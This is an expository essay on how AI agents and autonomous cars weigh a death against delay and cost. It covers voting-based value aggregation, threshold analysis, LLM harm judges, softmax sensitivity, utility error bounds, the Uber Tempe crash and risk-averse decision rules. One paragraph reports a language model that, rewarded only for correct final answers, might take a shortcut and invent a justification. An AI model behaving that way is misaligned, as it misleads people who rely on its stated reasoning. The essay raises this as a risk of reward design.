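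The program then averages everyone's weights into a single set. In an emergency, it calculates each option's utility and selects the option with the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, if their model is right, most common voting rules would also rank this option first or tied for first, so nobody has to choose among those rules. They intend the system only for cases where the car has no safe option and the law doesn't settle the matter.

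The program agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when choosing between two options and 95.1% of the time when choosing among ten. This comparison tests only whether averaging the weights loses much information. It can't show whether the individual models describe the voters well. They may not, because the program fitted 23 weights for each person from about 14 answers. In simulations with only ten features, the learning step reached 84.3% accuracy with 30 answers per person and 92.4% with 100. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) reduces the problem of having few answers per person by assuming that people in a group have related values, so each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

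Every outcome in the survey is certain, which is the more basic difficulty for a car. Awad and colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues also list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among their system's limitations.

Suppose a voter always answers in the survey that the car should kill one person instead of three. She would give the same answers whether she thinks three deaths are twice as bad as one or three times as bad. But the difference matters if the car has to choose between an 80% chance of killing one person and a 30% chance of killing three. If she thinks three deaths are twice as bad, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.6, and the car should risk killing the three. If she thinks they are three times as bad, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.9, and it should risk killing the one.

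The fitted utilities can't fill this gap, because they too reflect how consistently people choose. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly write of another team's kidney allocation system that if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient has nine times the value. The survey also has no dilemma in which the car could save everyone by arriving late, so it provides no information about c/L, which a car needs far more often than it needs to choose between victims.

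Another objection is that a poll can't establish what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, a 2022 critique, points out that judging a system by its agreement with poll answers uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Awad and colleagues, whose website visitors chose to take part, say policymakers shouldn't treat the results as conclusive even about what the public prefers. Noothigattu and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that philosophers have disagreed about the right principles for centuries, while the car has to do something. That is a fair argument for having some procedure, but a weaker one for this procedure, which counts a pedestrian's sex and profession because the website happened to include them.

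### Working back from a detector's threshold

A machine already in use also has a trade-off built into it, which its buyers may want to know. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) shows how to recover this trade-off from the machine's mistakes. The paper's simplest case is a detector that scores each situation and acts, for example by braking, when the score passes a threshold t. A lower threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms.

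Let M be the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm. Let π be the fraction of situations that are dangerous, d(t) the fraction of dangers the detector catches, and f(t) the fraction of safe situations in which it raises an alarm. The average loss is

F(1 − π)f(t) + Mπ(1 − d(t))

If the designer chose the threshold that minimises this loss, a tiny change in t makes no difference to it. The change in the cost of false alarms must then exactly balance the change in the cost of missed dangers:

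F(1 − π)f′(t) = Mπd′(t)

where f′ and d′ are the rates at which f and d change with the threshold. Rearranging gives the ratio:

M/F = [(1 − π)/π] × [f′(t)/d′(t)]

The same calculation works with counts. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1,000 of a million situations, and lowering the threshold slightly would catch one more pedestrian and cause 5,000 more needless stops. A designer who considers that change and finds it neither better nor worse treats one missed pedestrian as 5,000 times as bad as one needless stop. If one missed pedestrian in ten dies and the other misses do no harm, the designer treats one death as 50,000 times as bad as one needless stop.

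This improves on watching when a car brakes, because it uses the detector's actual error rates and doesn't require the car's estimate of the risk. But the ratio reflects the designer's values only if the designer knew those rates and chose the threshold to minimise the average loss. An engineer who copied the threshold from an earlier model, or set it to pass a regulator's test, may never have accepted the trade-off. The formula also assumes that correct actions cause no harm. If stopping for a real pedestrian can injure a passenger, M is only the extra harm from failing to stop.

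The ratio depends on where the machine operates. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in Naples, where far more people are about. If dangers are ten times as common and the detector is unchanged, the ratio in the example falls from 5,000 to about 500. Bontempi concludes that an Italian driver who accepts the car implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the car's designers did. It seems more likely that she doesn't know the error rates. The ratio is useful to a regulator as a description of what the car does in Naples, but the driver's accepting the car isn't much evidence that she agrees with that weight.

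The ratio is also hard to measure where it matters most, because measuring it requires a set of cases with known correct answers, and the slope d′(t) depends on the few dangers that the detector only just catches or misses. Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated detectors with known costs, and it recovered those costs well. He also extended it to continuous choices such as speed, where the weights must balance a higher risk of an accident against a lower risk of being late. He tested this in simulation too, with the risks known in advance.

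### Language models as judges of harm

Asking people about every possible error would be expensive, so *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models for most of the judging. It is a set of 15,000 questions for testing other language models. Half have answers, and the other half lack information or rest on a false premise, so a model should decline to answer those. A correct answer or a justified refusal scores +1, an unnecessary refusal scores −2, and a wrong answer receives a penalty specific to the question.

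To set those costs, Lei and colleagues showed the judges four questions at a time. The judges picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each group, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more joined if there was still no majority. A Bradley–Terry model then combined the judgments on 18,750 groups into a score η for each question, and the cost is

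L = 2 × e<sup>η − median η</sup>

This sets the median cost at 2. Lei and colleagues chose that figure partly because, in experiments with money, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The other costs range from 0.07 to 104.7.

Lei and colleagues checked the result on 1,500 questions by having 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of choices, with three students judging each group of four. The students' ranking and the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The rankings also agreed within categories, beyond broad differences such as medicine being riskier than trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores within each of 38 categories, none of 9,999 shuffles matched the students' ranking as well as the real scores did.

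This is good evidence that the models can rank errors roughly as educated people would. It is weaker evidence about actual harm, since the students weren't selected for knowing what happens to people who follow bad medical or legal advice. It doesn't test the sizes of the numbers assigned to the errors, because a rank correlation measures only their order.

The sizes of the penalties determine when a model should answer. Under UtilityBench's scoring, a model should answer an answerable question if its chance of being wrong is at most 3/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. For the question with the highest penalty, that is about one in 35. If every penalty were instead twice the square of its ratio to the median, the order and the correlation of 0.71 would stay the same, but the highest penalty would rise to about 5,500 and the acceptable chance of error would fall to about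 one in 1,800.

The worst error in UtilityBench is about 1,500 times as bad as the mildest. At the hidden crossing, with a death valued at $13 million, killing someone was more than 200 million times as bad as a ten-second delay. The two ranges needn't match, since a wrong answer rarely kills anyone. But the method would have trouble producing the wider range even where that range was correct. It rates an error as very harmful when judges consistently pick it as the worst of four, and they would pick it just as consistently whether the harm was fifty times as great as the others or fifty million times.

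## How sensitive are decisions to small differences in value?

None of the methods described so far gives an exact utility for a death. Designers therefore need to know how an agent's decisions change when the number is somewhat wrong, and how strongly the agent reacts to a small difference in expected utility between two options. This reaction depends on the agent's choice rule, which turns expected utilities into actions.

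### Choosing the best option always or usually

An agent that maximises expected utility ignores the size of the gap between its options. It brakes every time, whether braking is better by a thousandth of a point or by a thousand points. Another common rule, softmax, is the one that inverse reinforcement learning often assumes for people, with a sensitivity parameter α added. The probability of each option is proportional to e<sup>αu</sup>, where u is the option's expected utility and α is zero or more. If two options differ in utility by d, the agent picks the better one with probability

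1/(1 + e<sup>−αd</sup>)

| Sensitivity α | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |

When α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, it comes closer to always taking the best option. The chance that it picks an option of middling value can rise before it falls. If three options are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the agent picks the middle one 33% of the time when α is 0, 37% when α is 1, and 12% when α is 10.

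A softmax agent's choice between two options depends only on the product of its sensitivity α and the gap in utility, so multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as making the agent ten times as sensitive. Changing the scale doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best option. In the crossing example, if a delay has a utility of −1, a death has a utility of −1,000,000 and not braking carries a two-in-a-million risk of death, braking is better by 1, and a car with α = 1 brakes 73% of the time. If the designer rescales the same utilities to run from 0 to 1 and leaves α unchanged, the gap shrinks to a millionth and the car brakes only about half the time.

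Softmax is useful in training, because a learner has to try actions that don't yet look best. It also makes behaviour change gradually, whereas a car that always takes the best option switches from never braking to always braking as the risk rises from 0.99 to 1.01 in a million. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows more generally that when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can switch the whole policy from one to the other. Rewarding the agent for some randomness in its choices removes the jump, but the agent then sometimes takes an action it rates as worse. That would be hard to defend in a car on the road, which at α = 1 and a gap of 1 in value would fail to brake 27% of the times it should.

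A sudden switch between two actions does little harm if they are about equally good, but it can be dangerous if they differ in something the reward leaves out. In Xu's example, a language model is rewarded only for correct final answers, so sound reasoning gets the same reward as a shortcut followed by an invented justification. A small change in the reward could then lead the model to either one. Designers can also use this sensitivity, for instance by adding a slight penalty for wordiness to steer a model towards the shorter of two correct answers.

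### Measuring sensitivity in language models

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates the sensitivity parameter α for two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The analysis treats each model as having its own probabilities and utilities, using them to value each option, and then choosing by softmax. It sets the utility of the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1, because otherwise high sensitivity could not be distinguished from widely spaced utilities.

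The language models did two tasks. In one, they chose which of two to four insurance claims to send for investigation, and the possible consequences were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved it. In the other, they chose between gambles on draws from an urn, with prizes from $0 to $3 and sometimes unclear odds. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then chose among the assessments. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

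This table gives the estimated change in α for each one-point rise in temperature, with a 90% interval.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) |
| Urn gambles | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive at higher temperatures in both tasks. With the gambles, its estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. At those sensitivities, if two gambles differed in value by 0.02 (a fiftieth of the difference between winning nothing and winning $3), GPT-4o would pick the better one 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest.

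The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance test could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per point of temperature, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

The estimates cover assessing and choosing together, so they don't show which stage the temperature affected. Helzner also warns against reading α as a general rationality score or comparing it between tasks with different consequences. An agent with odd beliefs or terrible values can have a very high α, because α measures only how closely its choices follow those beliefs and values.

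It is much harder to recover an agent's beliefs and values from its choices than to show that it chooses consistently. In simulations with 50 choices, Helzner replaced half of them with gambles whose odds were known. This should in principle reveal the utilities, but it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only about 0.8%. Researchers may therefore need far more choices, or better-designed ones, to infer a language model's values than to show that it chooses consistently.

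None of the consequences in these tasks was nearly as bad as a death. If a safe passage had a utility of 1 and a death had a utility of 0, a 1% chance of killing someone would lower an option's utility by only 0.01. An agent with α = 110 would then drive on about a quarter of the time. Helzner's estimates don't apply to that scale, but a softmax agent needs a far higher sensitivity when one of the outcomes is a death.

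### Moving the threshold

Suppose now that the car always takes the best option, but its numbers are slightly wrong. It brakes when p is greater than c/L, so doubling L halves the threshold. With c = 1, raising L from one million to two million lowers the threshold from one in a million to one in two million.

The car compares pL with c, so an error in the probability p has the same effect as an equal proportional error in L. A car that estimates every risk at half its true size drives on at the same crossings as a car that uses half the correct L. If a car's risk estimates are double the true values and its L is half the correct value, the two errors cancel out.

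Errors in the probability p probably matter more than errors in the value L. The dollar values of a death considered earlier ranged from $10 million to $20 million, a factor of two, but a car's estimate of the probability that someone is standing behind a van could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An error in L also shifts every decision in the same direction, so a designer can correct it by changing one number, whereas p can be too high at one crossing and too low at the next.

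The number of decisions that change depends on how many situations lie near the threshold. When L doubles from one million to two million, the car changes its behaviour only where the risk is between one in two million and one in a million. For example, cars in each of three towns might pass through hidden crossings a million times a year.

| Town | Passes with a risk in that range | Decisions that change |
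|---|---|---|
| Nearly every crossing is clearly safe or clearly dangerous | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Risks vary evenly across six factors of ten, from one in a billion to one in a thousand | about 50,000 | 5% |
| Many similar crossings with a risk near the threshold | 300,000 | 30% |

A small change in the penalties assigned to outcomes alters a decision only where the options were already close. A designer therefore can't judge the change from the penalties alone and has to test it on a realistic mix of situations, as the engineers of ACAS X did with recorded encounters. The same applies to a language model whose exchange rate between two goods shifts with the wording of a prompt.

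A change in the value assigned to a death can alter many decisions but produce only a small gain or loss. In the third town, if the risks in the range average 0.75 in a million, the 300,000 extra stops prevent about 0.23 deaths a year. If a death is as bad as two million stops, preventing those deaths is worth 450,000 stops. The net gain is 150,000 stops, or half a stop per changed decision.

### How much a wrong utility can cost

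There is a general limit on the harm that small errors in utilities can do. Suppose the probabilities are right, but each written utility may differ from the true one by up to ε. An action's expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by probability, so it too is wrong by at most ε. Let a be the action the agent chooses and b the action that is truly best. Then

true EU(a) ≥ written EU(a) − ε

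written EU(a) ≥ written EU(b)

written EU(b) ≥ true EU(b) − ε

The middle line holds because the agent chose a. Putting the three together gives

true EU(a) ≥ true EU(b) − 2ε

so the chosen action is within 2ε of the best. The loss can be that large. If two actions are truly worth 10 and 8 and ε is 1, both might have a written value of 9, and the agent could take the one that is worse by 2. *RLAF* (2025) uses the same argument for a reward that a program has learned, but allows one error for the chosen policy and another for the best one. The loss is then at most the sum of the two errors.

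For an agent that acts repeatedly, errors can build up. With a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, a reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. If each step's reward is wrong by up to ε, the total for a run is wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Xu proves that when the reward at each step changes by up to ε, the total discounted reward under the best policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The argument for a single choice then applies to whole policies, with ε/(1 − γ) in place of ε, so the chosen policy's total is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore lower the total by up to 2 points when γ = 0.99, and by up to 20 when γ = 0.999.

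*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that if an agent's action in every situation is within ε(1 − γ) of the best one there, where γ is the discount factor, its total value is within ε of the best possible total. At γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses within 0.01 of the best action at every step loses at most 1 point in total.

Errors can also build up when the rewards are right but the agent misestimates the total reward still to come. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives Singh and Yee's bound on the resulting loss. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε in each situation, the agent can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198 times ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99, because it relies on the faulty estimates at every step.

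These bounds are reassuring when every utility is nearly right. They guarantee very little when the error is in the cost of a death, because ε has to cover the largest error in any outcome's utility, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose a death should cost $13 million and the designer sets it at $10 million. Then ε is $3 million, and the bound guarantees only that the car's choice is within $6 million of the best, even though the car is deciding whether to accept a delay worth about six cents.

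A better bound takes into account how likely the death is. If only the cost of a death is wrong, the loss from a bad choice is at most

(error in L) × (difference in the probability of death between the two actions)

At $10 million, the car brakes when the risk is above 5.6 in a billion, rather than above the correct threshold of 4.3 in a billion. It makes a mistake only when the risk falls between those two thresholds, so the loss is at most $3 million × 5.6 in a billion, or about 1.7 cents.

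Setting L too low can do more damage at a single crossing than setting it too high. If L is 1,000 times too high, the car makes needless stops, each of which wastes at most 5.6 cents. If L is 1,000 times too low, the car drives on at risks of up to 4.3 in a million, and at the highest of these risks the expected loss from a death is about $56. A designer who is unsure of L therefore has some reason to round it up. But low-risk crossings may be far more common than dangerous ones, and a thousand needless stops can waste as much as one $56 mistake.

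### Small rewards that add up

Small rewards can also add up within a reward function, even when the penalty for a death looks enormous. Suppose a car loses 1,000,000 points for killing someone and gains 0.01 points for every tenth of a second it drives 5 mph faster than it otherwise would. The bonuses add up to 360 points an hour, so about 2,800 hours of faster driving would offset the penalty for one death. A designer might miss this and assume the penalty will always outweigh the bonuses, because it is 100 million times as large as a single one.

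Suppose an autonomous car earns a bonus of 0.01 points for each tenth of a second it drives at the faster of two speeds, and loses one million points if it causes a death. Driving faster earns it 360 points an hour. If the extra speed raises the chance of a death by one in ten million per hour, the expected penalty rises by only 0.1 points, so the car will drive faster. To make the slower speed score higher, the designer would have to cut the bonus to less than about three millionths of a point per tenth of a second.

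Discounting doesn't solve this. The bonus and the extra risk both arise at every step, so a discount shrinks them in the same proportion.

Driving faster has some value, so a bonus that outweighs the risk isn't necessarily too large. We can check by converting it to money, as Knox and colleagues propose. The reward function counts a death as 1,000,000 points and an hour of faster driving as 360, so one death equals about 2,800 of those hours. If a death is valued at $13 million, each hour is worth about $4,700. Hardly any passenger would pay that much an hour to go 5 mph faster, so the bonus is far too large.

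### When −1 becomes −5

In one case from machine ethics research, changing a single utility can reverse the decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated library and a student who starts revising the night before a test. The library's records show that all the other students have borrowed the same book. The library can use these records to recommend the book, or ignore them. If the other students find out that it used their records, they may feel that it has treated them unfairly.

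After a recommendation, there is a 60% chance that the student uses the book. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so recommending it gives an overall chance of

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Ignoring the records leaves the chance of a pass at 0.30. The other students have a 5% chance of finding out about a recommendation. If a pass is worth 1, the expected utilities depend on how bad it would be for the other students to find out.

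| Utility if the others find out | Recommend | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| −4.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The ranking reverses at −4.8. With the value at −5, recommending the book also comes out ahead if the chance of discovery is below 4.8% rather than 5%. A library could hardly estimate either number that precisely.

If the true value is −5, a wrong choice loses only 0.01, a hundredth of the value of a pass. If the true value is −1 but the designer writes −5, the library ignores the records and loses 0.19. The simple bound allows a loss of up to 8, twice the error of 4. The bound that uses the probability of the bad outcome allows 4 × 0.05, or 0.2, slightly more than the actual loss.

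Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, rather than simply adding up expected utilities. The agent imagines each possible outcome and asks whether, looking back, it should have acted differently given what it knew at the time. In their utilitarian version, an outcome counts against an action if another action could have led to something better and had at least as high an expected utility. The agent picks the action with the highest total probability of outcomes that don't count against it.

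With a utility of −1, the procedure recommends the book, because the student's failure would count against ignoring the records. With −5, it ignores the records, because the other students' discovery of the recommendation would now count against making it. This is the same reversal as before. When all the utilities are on one scale, the action with the higher expected utility can always be defended against the objection, so the procedure is just as sensitive to the number.

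Kolker and colleagues sort utilities into classes and give higher classes lexical priority over lower ones, so a designer doesn't have to say how many apples are worth a holiday in Hawaii. If the library puts discovery in the higher class and passing in the lower one, it ignores the records regardless of whether discovery has a utility of −1, −5 or −0.001.

This removes the sensitivity to the number, but the recommendation now depends on which outcome is in the higher class. If passing is in the higher class, the library recommends the book even if the other students are certain to find out. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however small its probabilities are. If discovery is in the higher class, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be enough to withhold the book, even though withholding it would lower the student's chance of passing by 24 percentage points.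 A car that uses delay only to break ties between risks of death has the same problem.

### One second in Tempe

Designers can also build a trade-off into an agent's timing, without writing down a penalty for a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

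| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
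| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when its operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact. She had been looking down towards her phone and braked only after the car hit the pedestrian.

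The one-second pause was a deliberate feature that Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. After the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

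Preventing false alarms is a reasonable goal, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The fault was that the pause was the same length in every emergency. A one-second pause might make little difference with four seconds left, but with 1.2 seconds left it used up most of the time in which the car could have slowed down. ACAS X also sometimes waits before alerting, but its table compares the expected outcomes of waiting and of acting now.

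The software's limits on sudden braking seem to have mattered more than the pause. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but the deceleration could grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before the impact under those limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no pause, the same calculation gives about 23 mph, which would have been much less likely to kill her.

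The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, because errors are expected in a system under development. But it concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to keep the car's radar from interfering with Uber's.

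Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the pause was never useful, because by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash.

A larger penalty for a death would probably not have made the car brake earlier, because the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It discarded the record of the woman's movements each time it reclassified her, and it couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber changed both behaviours and simulated the crash with a newer version of the software. In the simulation, that version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the collision.

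## How cautious should an agent be about small chances of death?

A car at a hidden crossing will rarely kill more than one person, but an agent that runs a power grid could kill thousands with one mistake. Suppose the agent can either shut down a substation, which will certainly kill one patient on a home ventilator, or leave it on, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a wider failure that kills 1,000 people. Both options kill one person on average and differ only in how much the number of deaths could vary, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

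### Four rules for the same choice

If utility is linear in deaths, n deaths have a utility of −n. One certain death has a utility of −1, and a 0.001 chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected utility of 0.001 × (−1,000), which is also −1, so the agent is indifferent between them.

An agent can be cautious and still maximise expected utility if each further death counts for more than the one before. If the utility of n deaths is u(n) = −n², one certain death scores −1, but a 0.001 chance of 1,000 deaths scores 0.001 × (−1,000²) = −1,000.

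Conditional value at risk counts every death equally but averages only the worst cases:

CVaR<sub>α</sub>(Z) = (1/α) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup> VaR<sub>τ</sub>(Z) dτ

Here Z is the loss, measured in deaths, and α is the share of cases that counts as the worst. The value at risk, VaR<sub>τ</sub>(Z), is the smallest number z for which the chance of more than z deaths is at most τ. With α at 5%, the certain death scores 1. The worst 5% of the gamble's cases include the entire 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths, so they average 0.001 × 1,000/0.05 = 20 deaths. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, recommend this measure for robots, along with weighted mixtures of it at different values of α. They point out that judging a car only by its worst case would be too strict, because the car would never leave the garage.

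The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, changes the weight of the probabilities instead. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

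The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². With u(n) = −n, it scores the gamble at −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,000, or about −2, and the certain death at −1, so it prefers the certain death. A risk-seeking agent with r(p) = √p scores the gamble at about −0.5 and prefers it.

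| Rule | Certain death | Gamble | Number of certain deaths as bad as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility −n | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Utility −n² | −1 | −1,000 | 31.6 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% (a cost, so lower is better) | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Squaring the number of deaths makes 1,000 certain deaths a million times as bad as one. Under the last two rules, 1,000 certain deaths are only 1,000 times as bad, so a designer who thinks every life counts equally can still use either rule to build a cautious agent.

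At the hidden crossing, squaring the number of deaths changes nothing, because at most one person dies. If c is the disutility of braking and L is the disutility of a death, a car using r(p) = p² brakes when p is above about c/(2L), and one using conditional value at risk over the worst 5% of outcomes brakes when p is above c/(20L). Doubling L would have the same effect as the first rule, and multiplying it by 20 would have the same effect as the second, so an observer at the crossing couldn't tell a cautious risk attitude from a high value of life.

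### The case for caution

Many people find caution reasonable when lives are at stake. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to one where it has a 50% chance of saving three. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that choice. A centre that maximises expected lives saved would take the gamble even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

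Buchak's rule can also explain the Allais choices, which expected utility theory cannot fit with any set of utilities. Let utility equal money in millions of dollars and r(p) = p². The certain million scores 1, while the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.5, or about 0.995. In the other pair, an 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million scores 0.025. The agent therefore makes the same choices as most people, which violate the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Buchak argues that two people can agree on the value of every outcome and still reasonably differ over how much weight to give the worse ones.

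This shows that a cautious agent can be coherent, but not that a machine should accept more expected deaths among strangers for the sake of caution.

The agent's probabilities may also be wrong. Conditional value at risk over the worst 5% gives the same score as assuming the worst probabilities that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as estimated. In the substation example, this means assuming a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths, which again gives 20. Majumdar and Pavone note that every measure in the family they recommend can be read as protection against such errors. This is a good practical reason for caution at a hidden crossing, where the car's estimate of the risk is rough. But the measure inflates well-measured risks as much as rough estimates, and an engineer who knows which estimates are rough could raise only those.

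### What caution costs

An agent that uses conditional value at risk over the worst 5% of outcomes would let 19 people die for certain to avoid a gamble that threatens 1,000 people and kills one on average. If the 19 are drawn at random from those 1,000, avoiding the gamble raises each person's risk of dying from 0.1% to 1.9%. That is hard to justify to any of them, at least if the agent's probabilities are right.

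Conditional value at risk can also make an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose a car will learn at the next junction which of two equally likely roads is open. One costs $10 for certain. The other has a 25% chance of costing $20 and otherwise costs nothing. If the measure averages the worst half of cases, it gives $10 for either road. Before the junction, however, the worst half of cases across both roads includes every chance of losing $20, and the average is $12.50. The car would therefore pay $11 now to cancel the trip, but at the junction it would refuse to pay $11 to avoid either road. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the measure one step at a time, working back from the last step, which here gives $10 both before and at the junction. They acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

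Some popular measures of risk do worse. To penalise spread, a robot might add the variance of a plan's costs to their average and choose the plan with the lowest total. Suppose one plan costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The plans score 3.75 and 3.44, so the robot picks the second, even though its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher.

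### Many copies of one design

A risk that a person faces once in a lifetime may come up thousands of times for a fleet of autonomous cars. In another of Thoma's examples, a car that stays in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes results in fewer expected deaths (0.002 rather than 0.003), but Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

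Suppose a designer must set one policy for 100,000 such cases, all independent. Always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while always changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. At that scale, caution in each case almost certainly means more deaths overall, so the designer should minimise expected deaths.

Only some kinds of caution would keep the car in its lane in this example. A utility of −n² for n deaths would, but conditional value at risk over the worst 5% and Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would both have it change lanes, because they multiply the two small risks by nearly the same factor. People who would stay in lane may also be reluctant to steer into someone else's path, which has little to do with the spread of deaths.

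Repetition also does less to make the death toll predictable when disasters are rare. If an operator takes the substation gamble 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least 2,000 people do, whereas taking the certain option 1,000 times kills exactly 1,000. The gamble's total would settle close to its average only after something like a million repetitions, and no operator will face the choice that often.

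A more basic problem is that cars in a fleet share their software, so their risks aren't independent. Suppose the 0.1% chance of a crash is an average over two possibilities. There is a 95% chance that the software judges other cars' speeds well, which makes the true risk 0.05%, and a 5% chance that it has a fault, which makes the true risk 1.05%. Over 100,000 lane changes, the expected number of deaths is still 200. But there is now a 5% chance of about 2,100 deaths, so the fleet as a whole faces a single large gamble. Majumdar and Pavone cover this case with an axiom that if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, running both doesn't reduce risk through diversification.

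If the company noticed the pattern, it could withdraw faulty software long before 2,100 people had died. Withdrawing software protects the public from faults that kill people gradually, but it does little against an update that disables every car's brakes on the same morning.

### Whose caution should the agent have?

Thoma calls the general difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't be morally responsible acts on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear which one. It could stand in for the individual user, who faces a risky choice once and may reasonably want to play safe, or for the designer or regulator, who sets the policy for every copy and sees the combined results. These people can want the agent to behave differently even if they share the same values and probabilities.

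She gives two main arguments for siding with the user. First, it seems unfair to hold owners responsible for choices that make sense only across a whole fleet. Second, where reasonable people disagree about risk, a company or government should perhaps let each person choose the setting. In favour of the designer's view, designers decide thousands of cases at once, and they would have to ignore foreseeable deaths to copy each user's caution. Luck also partly determines which owner's car meets a stumbling pedestrian, which is a reason to place responsibility above the level of individual owners.

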